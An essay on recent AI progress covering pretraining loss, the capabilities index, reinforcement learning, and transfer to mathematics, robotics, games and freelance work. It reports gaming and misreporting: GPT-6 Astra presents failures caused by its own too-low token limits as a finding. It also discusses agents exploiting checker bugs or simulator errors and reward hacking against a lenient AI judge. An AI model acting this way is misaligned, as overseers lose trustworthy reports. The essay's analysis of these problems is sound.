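OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The model had also been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the results to the loss alone or treat 0.76 as a threshold. No one predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Yudkowsky remarked when he saw the chart.

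### What it costs to lower the loss

A group at OpenAI reported in 2020 that loss falls as a power of the computation used in training. With a floor added, the relation is

L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is the computation, C₀ and α are constants fitted to experiments, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody could predict every token a person writes. The 2020 study set E to zero and found an α of about 0.05 for text. With those values, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the remaining loss by 11%.

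GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of 0.904. By this formula, getting from there to Astra's 0.761 should take about 31 times as much computation, or about 790 times as much if E were 0.4 and α stayed the same. These figures are only illustrations, since the constants for OpenAI's test text are not public and nobody knows its floor. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki concedes the floor is unknown. Close to the floor, a tiny fall in loss might go with a large gain in intelligence.

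Better methods get more out of each calculation, so they have the same effect as a larger C. Lately they seem to have mattered more than hardware. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. A gap of five times or less in computation is much too small to explain the difference between GPT-4 and the Claude models of 2026.

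*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, by Patel and Han (2026), gives some idea of which methods helped. They took the best public recipe for building and training a model and the best public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on many combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data helped as much as using 12 times the computation, and six years of better model design helped as much as using 3.7 times the computation. The two kinds of improvement were nearly independent, and together they matched using about 44 times the computation.

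The 2019 data was about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the public collections drew on the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out pages that would help a model learn. Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for the largest models, with good reason, because their runs were ten million times smaller than 10^26 operations. Small models have little capacity, so bad text harms them more than it harms large models, which can take in nearly everything. New designs also kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit the experiment couldn't measure.

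### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models (networks after pretraining and before reinforcement learning) on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The fitted line drops by 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with about 0.07 in the three years before it.

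Thirteen points are not many for fitting a trend and estimating its breakpoint, and some are near duplicates, since GPT-4o and o1 have nearly identical loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Even four times would be a big change, so it matters whether it is real and, if so, what caused it.

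Part of the break may come from a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for the change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer had about twice as many possible tokens, so it could cover the same text with fewer, longer ones that are harder to predict. If it needed 5% fewer, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have scored 0.96 instead of 0.91. The change could therefore have hidden some progress in 2023 and 2024, in which case the real break is smaller than it looks. But it does little to explain the fall in 2026. A tokenizer could produce the whole drop from 0.904 to 0.761 only by cutting the same text into 19% more tokens.

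Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the test set is small, which makes each score less certain. But every model had to predict the same text, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves. Ord also objects that the test set consists of code and that companies have been putting more code into training, which could make the models look better at prediction in general than they are. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a study of models whose weights anyone can download, gives some reassurance. Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and found that the choice of text made little difference to his results.

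The best explanation so far comes from gw (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong commenter, who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then succeeded. Around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, human researchers kept improving data and methods throughout, but OpenAI couldn't use most of their work in a full-size model until 2026, when it also had far more computing power available.

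The flat stretch before the break supports this. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4 from almost three years earlier. Over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of about 0.041 a year, which is nearly twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one.

Anthropic's curve is a useful comparison because Anthropic had no such gap to make up. Its scores come from different text, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, but they can show whether Anthropic's own progress sped up. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of about 0.02 a year. It then fell to 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2 and to 0.225 with an unreleased model in November. From April to November, the loss fell at a rate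 of about 0.043 a year, twice the earlier rate. METR also sees a speed-up at Anthropic, though a less clear one than at OpenAI, and thinks OpenAI's flat years may explain part of the difference.

AI may also have helped to cause the break by doing some of the research. According to 杨, Pachocki says models have started to contribute ideas for pretraining methods. This explanation fits the later part of the decline better than the start. Researchers must have settled much of the design during 2025 for a model that appeared in February or March 2026, and coding agents often got stuck for much of 2025. AI could have contributed much more to the autumn models. These explanations are compatible, and the backlog seems the most likely main cause of the break itself.

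### What the loss leaves out

Loss says nothing about what reinforcement learning adds, because OpenAI measures it before that stage begins. For the finished product, the usual yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score by assuming that a model's result on each test follows an S-shaped curve:

result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

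Here c is the model's capability, d is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of c, d and a that best fit all the known results at once. The scale is fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On a test with d = 140 and a = 0.1, the formula gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 27% and GPT-5 73%. Because models take overlapping sets of tests, a model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even if they didn't take all the same tests. But the spacing between scores depends on the assumed curve, so a ten-point gain near 110 may not be the same improvement as one near 150.

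Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 study of loss, compares the two measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. His figures for OpenAI's models, as 机器之心 reports them, use Anthropic's internal version of the ECI and are close to Epoch AI's own scores.

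| Model | Loss | ECI, Anthropic's version | ECI, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

OpenAI made o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and GPT-4.5 mainly with a larger pretraining run. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at prediction than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, also improved on the index, from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5, while their loss stayed at 0.279.

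Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, yet Epoch AI scores them at 137.6 and 158.7. So OpenAI gained 21 points in 14 months with hardly any improvement in prediction. Reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gain, since developers also gave models tools and let them write much longer answers.

These figures don't give a fixed rate for converting a fall in loss into a gain in ECI. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and Anthropic's index rose by 10 points. At that rate, the further fall of 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added 41 points, but the actual increase was 39.4. This would mean that two years of reinforcement learning slightly lowered the index, which can't be right. The gain in ECI from a given fall in loss must depend on what else the developers do with the model.

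The timing of the two measures doesn't match either. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on the index rose by about 6 points a year for models without long reasoning, and by 14 a year from September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. The break in OpenAI's loss came 17 months later, but the index showed no similar acceleration then. Its top score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, which is close to the existing trend of 14 points a year.

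OpenAI's models have improved much faster at prediction, but their overall progress on the ECI has not sped up. Techkoll describes a hypothesis from METR's researchers that may explain this. The ECI lets models write as much as they like, so scores also depend on how well models use extra tokens when they answer. OpenAI's gains may have come mostly from longer and better reasoning until late 2025, and more from prediction since. If so, gains from reinforcement learning have slowed at OpenAI, offsetting the faster gains from prediction.

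nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of comments, pointed out in late 2026 that the ECI trend hides a difference between companies. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled too. Many people credit Anthropic's speed-up, which METR noted in a study of the company, to coding agents that help with research. But nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The simpler explanation is that each company sped up once, when it adopted reinforcement learning on a large scale.

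Epoch AI has other evidence for this. It checked four measures for a speed-up and found none in the one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. If better prediction had caused the general acceleration, one would expect WeirdML scores to speed up too.

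Ivanov comes closest to measuring the split between prediction and reinforcement learning. He fitted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their base models' loss and their release dates. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35 to 75%) came from something other than better prediction. The remaining 6.4 points a year are close to Epoch AI's old rate of 6 for models without long reasoning. This may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if reinforcement learning had added to a steady older trend.

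Ivanov estimates that half of recent progress came from something other than better prediction. That is a decent estimate for open models but, as he says himself, a shakier one for OpenAI and Anthropic. The non-prediction half includes imitation of stronger models' answers as well as reinforcement learning. Pretraining and later training are also hard to separate, because pretraining text now contains a lot of worked reasoning that models produced after reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent gain from better prediction therefore comes from earlier models' reinforcement learning.

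### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

Suppose reward only makes a model do more often what it could already do occasionally. Then reinforcement learning would eventually run out of things to improve, and further progress would have to wait for better pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

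pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training a model by reward can make it much more reliable while slightly narrowing the range of problems it can solve. On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves one 10% of the time and the other 2% of the time, while the model trained by reward solves them 90% and 0% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 6% and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

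Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when each model had one attempt, but their base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers did add new abilities, so the test could detect them.

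Lucky guesses explain some of this. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including it. But the team checked the reasoning on some hard problems and found valid solutions, and guessing can't explain the programming results, because the code has to pass tests. A better objection is that many of the training runs were short.

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia ran reinforcement learning for longer, training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. On some of the puzzles, the starting model failed on every attempt, while the trained model solved them reliably. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. Where it was already strong, the longer training sometimes narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as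 in Yue's results. The starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it was not purely a product of pretraining, but it still lacked the abilities that reinforcement learning added.

Companies have since run such training much longer. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to keep improving over "many thousands of steps", without letting the model copy a stronger one. Its gains were roughly log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in training added about the same amount. If the method had only brought out a small stock of hidden ability, the gains would probably have leveled off sooner. This isn't proof, because nobody knows how big the stock was.

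The distinction matters little for long tasks. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 60% of the time will complete all of them about once in 120 billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises that to 99% a step, the model will complete all 50 about 60% of the time. Even if the base model had the ability all along, nobody could have got the result out of it. Yue's finding shows a limit on what short training does for short problems, but it is much weaker evidence about research projects that take thousands of steps, which are what matter for step 4 of the argument for urgency.

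### What more reinforcement learning would cost

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord argues that learning from reward is extremely inefficient. He compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning supply for the same amount of computation. Pretraining provides one bit or more per token. Marking an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit for the whole answer, and only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits. Because answers can run to tens of thousands of tokens, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning is between a thousand and a million times less efficient, and the gap grows as tasks get longer. LeCun made much the same point when he compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake.

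DeepSeek's R1-Zero raised its AIME score about fivefold by training on 5.3 million practice answers. Marking each one right or wrong supplied at most 5.3 million bits of feedback, or two-thirds of a megabyte. The model can't have learned much mathematics from so little feedback, but it could easily have learned which of its existing habits to use, which favours Yue's view. However, a language model that works through a problem can also learn things that were in neither the reward nor its training text, just as AlphaZero discovered chess openings from the rules and its own calculations.

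Bits are therefore a poor guide to how much a model gains, but the amount of computation still matters. Reinforcement learning seemed easy to scale up at first because it started so small. If it uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a company can do ten times as much and raise the total by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that matching the benefit of letting a model think 100 times as long takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He concluded that the easy gains were nearly over.

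Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied the shape of the gains directly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that success on a fixed kind of problem follows an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. A model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a B of 1 and a halfway point of 10,000 hours, reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 56% after 100,000 and 59.6% after a million. The last 900,000 hours add less than four percentage points. Progress looks log-linear in the middle of such a curve, so Microsoft's results are compatible with a ceiling that would show up with more computation.

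Some choices of reinforcement learning method only made performance improve faster, but others raised the level at which it stopped improving, and so did starting from a larger model. This is the best reason not to treat prediction and reinforcement learning as competing explanations, since a better base model lets reinforcement learning achieve more. In practice, laboratories would also add new and harder problems instead of training on the same kind until it stopped helping.

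It is an open question how much further today's base models could go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that more training after pretraining would be enough to produce an AI researcher better than any human, though they don't claim to know. Ord's figures suggest that this training would be expensive, but no one has shown that current models are near the limit of their research ability.

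### How fast the loss might fall from here

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. Estimates of how long the remaining drop will take depend on which rate of decline one considers normal.

| Yearly fall in loss | Where the rate comes from | Loss reaches 0.70 | Loss reaches 0.68 |
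|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | METR's line since February 2026 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.041 | OpenAI's average since GPT-4 | September 2027 | February 2028 |
| 0.022 | METR's line before February 2026 | May 2028 | April 2029 |

If the break was mainly a backlog, the middle row is the most sensible guess for what follows. If AI research assistants caused much of it, progress could be faster than the top row, and Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. The bottom row would require OpenAI to falter again or the supply of better data to run out. Patel and Han see no sign of that yet, but because better data accounted for most of the improvement in their small models, they think it is crucial whether artificial text can replace internet text once developers have filtered the internet as well as they can.

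Ivanov estimates that if the loss stopped falling, models would still improve about half as fast as they do now, at least until reinforcement learning became too expensive or reached its limits. Three years of progress would then take about six, far less than the decades LeCun once expected.

OpenAI's next few base models should help distinguish these cases. A company can use up a two-year backlog only once, so if the loss is still falling at 0.156 a year in late 2027, gw's explanation will no longer be enough to account for the decline.

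## Whether skills learned in simulators and checkable tasks carry over to the world

Reinforcement learning improved recent models so much partly because developers used it on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Step 2 of the argument for urgency treats this kind of practice as unlimited, which is nearly true of games and formal proofs. A chess engine can play millions of games under the same rules, and a proof checker takes very little compute. But a robot that practises cooking uses up ingredients, and a company may wait a year to find out whether a business decision was a good one. If skills learned in simulators and on checkable tasks don't carry over to work like this, steps 1 to 3 describe something narrower than general competence.

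### Why exact marking matters

Suppose a model gets a task right with probability p. The marker accepts every right answer, but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the model succeeds half the time, a marker that passes 1% of wrong answers does little harm, because 99% of the answers it accepts are right. If the model succeeds once in a thousand tries, only 9% of the accepted answers are right, and reinforcement learning would mostly teach the model to produce wrong answers that the marker accepts. If the marker passes no wrong answers, every reward goes to a right answer, however hard the task is. Exact marking therefore matters most on the hardest problems.

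For proofs written in Lean, f is very close to zero. The mathematician Kit Yates points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that checking a proof in Lean is far more stringent than asking another language model whether it looks convincing.

Even so, Lean is software and has bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs that year, and that people found several in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but he still wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

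### Mathematics from 2023 to 2026

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. A specialised system, AlphaProof, was already well ahead of them. Wang, in *Mathematics in the Age of Machines*, dates its olympiad-level solutions to the summer of 2024. Lean checked those solutions, but people first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. A year later, general language models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary English, which human graders marked.

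In early 2026 models began to prove minor conjectures. Sceptics suspected that nobody had seriously tried these problems, or that similar solutions were already in print. Later results did not fit that explanation. In May an OpenAI model disproved the Unit Distance Conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published ten more results in August and its Navier-Stokes solution in September. In October it released another 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

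In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this was translation rather than discovery. On 20 November, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on Navier-Stokes than OpenAI's.

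The check on the Riemann proof had four parts, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. A program can't do this part, because it can't tell what mathematicians meant.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines and got the same raw proof.
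3. Two independent tools confirmed that this proof ends in exactly mathlib's statement, and not in something slightly different.
4. Several checkers, including con-leche, verified the steps. They worked on an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

All this took about a day. Checking the work was far easier than producing it, even though the proof is too long for anyone to read.

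These results are strong evidence for steps 2 and 3 within mathematics. The models practised on problems with known answers and then solved problems that no one had solved before, so they did not just memorise solutions. Skill in mathematics also seems to go with skill in programming, the other large checkable field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and scored 164 on the software version, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. That gap is less than three months of progress at the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year.

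### Choosing what to prove

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that proving statements is only one part of mathematics, and not the most important. Somebody also has to decide which statements are worth proving. He points out that with 50 symbols and 80 characters to a line, for example, one line of a journal could hold about 10^136 different strings, compared with about 10^80 particles in the observable universe. Most of the strings are nonsense, but the rest are still far too many to work through. A machine that went through the list would never reach the unit distance problem, even if it could settle any statement in a microsecond or judge how interesting each one was. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while considering very few of the bad ones.

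Ord measures this in bits. A theorem on that 80-character line would contain about 451 bits, 450 from the yes-or-no question it answers and one from the proof. He concludes that finding the question can be half the work or more. The count exaggerates his point, because bits measure how many possibilities someone has ruled out, not how hard it was to rule them out. Mathematicians have spent 167 years on the last bit of the Riemann hypothesis, for example.

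Ord's argument about training is better. Nobody has a good test of whether a mathematical question is worth asking, so developers lack both good training data and a checkable reward for this skill. A model could have picked it up from reading mathematics or proving theorems, but Ord sees very little evidence either way. He ranks inventing whole new fields, such as probability theory, above asking good questions. The main ideas of higher-dimensional and curved geometry needed no advanced knowledge, he says, and someone could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for about two thousand years.

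Patel accepts this but draws the opposite conclusion, since AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without any such ability. He also thinks AI research needs that ability less than mathematics does. Ord says AI may close the gap very quickly. His distinction gives a useful test of transfer. If models trained to prove theorems start asking questions that mathematicians take up, they will have learned a skill that their training didn't reward.

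### Making simulated physics good enough

A physics engine is less exact than a proof checker. Suppose a simulator sets the coefficient of friction between a block and a robot's finger at 0.8 when the real value is 0.6. A robot trained there will learn the lightest grip that works in the simulator, and it will drop the real block.

Engineers can measure friction more carefully, but they can't measure everything. Domain randomisation avoids the problem by changing the simulator's settings on every attempt. If ξ stands for one set of values for friction, weight, lighting and so on, training looks for the network θ with the highest average score across all of them:

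maximise, over θ, the average over ξ of R(θ, ξ)

Here R(θ, ξ) is the reward the network receives in a simulator with settings ξ. If friction ranges from 0.4 to 1.2, a grip that works only at 0.8 gets a low average reward. The robot has to find a grip that works across the whole range, or sense how the block is sliding and adjust. To a robot that can do either, the real world looks like one more variation of the simulator.

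In a classic 2018 demonstration, OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to show whichever side was requested. The training ran in simulation and packed about a hundred years of practice into 50 hours on a large computer. The real hand then typically managed 13 turns in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. A version trained without randomising the simulation typically managed none. The network had a memory, so it could infer the properties of the block and hand during an attempt.

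In 2019 OpenAI's robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube. The training program started with fixed simulator settings and widened the range of each one whenever the network was doing well, much as Absolute Zero's proposer sets harder exercises for a better solver. After about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand completed the hardest scrambles 20% of the time and easier ones 60%. An ordinary program chose the moves, and the network only had to carry them out without dropping the cube. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021 because, one of its founders said, other fields had much more data.

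Flying turned out to be easier than handling objects. In 2023 a team from the University of Zurich and Intel described Swift, a racing drone that learned in a simulator in about an hour on one workstation. The team had measured how the real drone differed from the simulated one and built those differences into the simulator. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. A drone touches only air, which simulators model fairly well at racing speeds, whereas a hand has to grip objects, and tiny differences in shape or friction determine whether they slip. So simulated practice can carry over to the physical world very well if the simulator accurately models the physics that the task depends on.

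### Practising inside a learned world

Writing a simulator by hand is slow, and nobody knows how to write one for an ordinary kitchen. Developers can train a world model on recordings instead. Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind researchers published in September 2025, shows how this works in the video game Minecraft:

1. A network watches about 2,500 hours of recorded play and learns to predict the next frames, given the earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
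2. The researchers then train it further to imitate what the players did and to predict when a task has succeeded.
3. The agent practises inside the world model. It picks actions, the model generates what would happen, and the success predictor supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.
4. Only then does the agent play the real game.

Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its hour-long test games and found a diamond in 0.7% of them. The diamond rate is very low, but finding one can take more than 20,000 actions, and the agent had never practised in the real game. If this worked for a robot, it could make its worst mistakes in simulation, without damaging anything real.

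An agent trained in a learned model may learn to exploit the model's errors. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber found this in 2018 when they trained an agent inside a learned model of a game about dodging fireballs. The agent survived for about 2,090 of a possible 2,100 steps in the model, because it had found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. In the real game it lasted about 190 steps, slightly worse than an agent that moved at random. When they made the model's predictions more random, the agent lasted only about 920 steps in the model but about 1,090 in the real game. This is another use of domain randomisation, and it works for the same reason.

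Other DeepMind systems are built for a variety of environments. Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets a person or an agent move around in it for a few minutes. SIMA 2, from November 2025, is an agent built on Google's Gemini model that plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor and could follow instructions in Genie 3 worlds it had never seen. DeepMind also had Gemini invent tasks and score the results, so that the agent could improve without human examples. Absolute Zero used the same arrangement but checked answers with Python, and Gemini's judgement of a video clip is much easier to fool than a Python check.

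In 2026 developers began to adapt these models to real machines. In February the self-driving car company Waymo described a world model built on Genie 3 that generates what a car's cameras and laser sensors would record in rare events, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This is a reasonable answer to Brooks's example of a pedestrian on a pogo stick, provided that the simulated pedestrian moves like a real one. In the same month Nvidia described DreamZero, a robot controller that predicts both a short video of what should happen next and the movements needed to make it happen. In tests on real robots, it performed more than twice as well in new tasks and surroundings as leading controllers that did not predict video.

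### Robots in unfamiliar places

A robot that succeeds in the laboratory where it trained may not succeed elsewhere, so the useful tests involve unfamiliar objects and rooms. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2, a robot controller made from a model pretrained on web text and images, succeeded in 62% of such tests. The previous version, which had learned only from robot data, succeeded in 32%. RT-2 had learned something from web data about objects that no robot had handled, which supports step 1 and counts against the strongest form of LeCun's argument about physical knowledge.

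In 2025, Meta added only 62 hours of robot recordings to the million hours of video used to train V-JEPA 2, then tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data. The tasks were simple, but it picked up a cup and put it in the right place only 80% of the time, and did the same with a box only 65% of the time.

In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on more useful work, and the model tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Performance improved as the training data included more homes, and with about a hundred it nearly matched that of a model trained in the test home itself. This suggests that the versions trained on fewer homes lacked varied practice more than some further ability. But tidying tolerates small errors, since a sock can lie anywhere in the basket.

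Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 has made "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". But the forecast for 2027 that Erdil gave Patel implies that robots could not yet do even laundry at human speed in late November. Robots have improved a lot since OpenAI's robot hand, but no result in robotics compares with the progress in mathematics.

### New games

Video games fall between proofs and office work, because their rules are exact but the player has to learn them. Epoch AI tests models on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game in which they have to read the screen, click on the right things and plan for hours. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20%, compared with about 85% for top human players. Models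 have read a great deal about the game, which is nearly ten years old, so the researchers also tested them on the sequel, which came out this year. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, so some of the skill clearly didn't come from memory. That setting is easier than the original's, and top players won about 95% of games on it.

ARC-AGI-3 is a purer test of the same thing. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. Players who need fewer moves score higher. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%.

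GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for the previous version, also with an adapter. According to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, this adapter lets the model keep its earlier reasoning between steps. Commercial products often do that, so the higher score is fair, but it isn't comparable with scores on the standard setup. It also suggests that most of the remaining 30 points depended on keeping earlier reasoning.

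Between March and the autumn, language models became able to learn an unfamiliar game. The organisers warn, with good reason, that a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. These are still computer games with exact rules and a definite end, and a laboratory can generate thousands of similar ones for practice.

### Work that people have to judge

Most paid work has no fixed set of rules. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, audio, data analysis and jewellery design. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects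 where the agent's work is at least as good.

| Agent | When reported | Share of projects | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Anthropic published the last figure, along with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise from 6 projects to 99 in 13 months came from better equipment rather than better models. In the mid-2026 tests, each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Workers would also get such equipment, so it doesn't make the score less real.

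The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models almost correctly but accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if it accepted all the good ones, about two-thirds of the work it accepted was bad. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, which today's agents do badly. Reinforcement learning with this judge would mostly teach models to make attractive pictures.

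Agents did about as well on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones. They could finish coding or digital art in minutes that would take people hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a game that runs in real time. This is some evidence against the view that AI lacks a general ability to stay on course during long projects.

Epoch AI ran a smaller and stricter test on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged AI on 11 tasks by the standards they apply to colleagues. The tasks included designing graphics, writing short reports and planning experiments. Each model got the context a new employee would have, one attempt and no help. In October the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and every piece of work would have needed revision. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks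 that required judgement.

In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limits so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee could also set the limits too low, but most would be suspicious when so many runs produced no answer.

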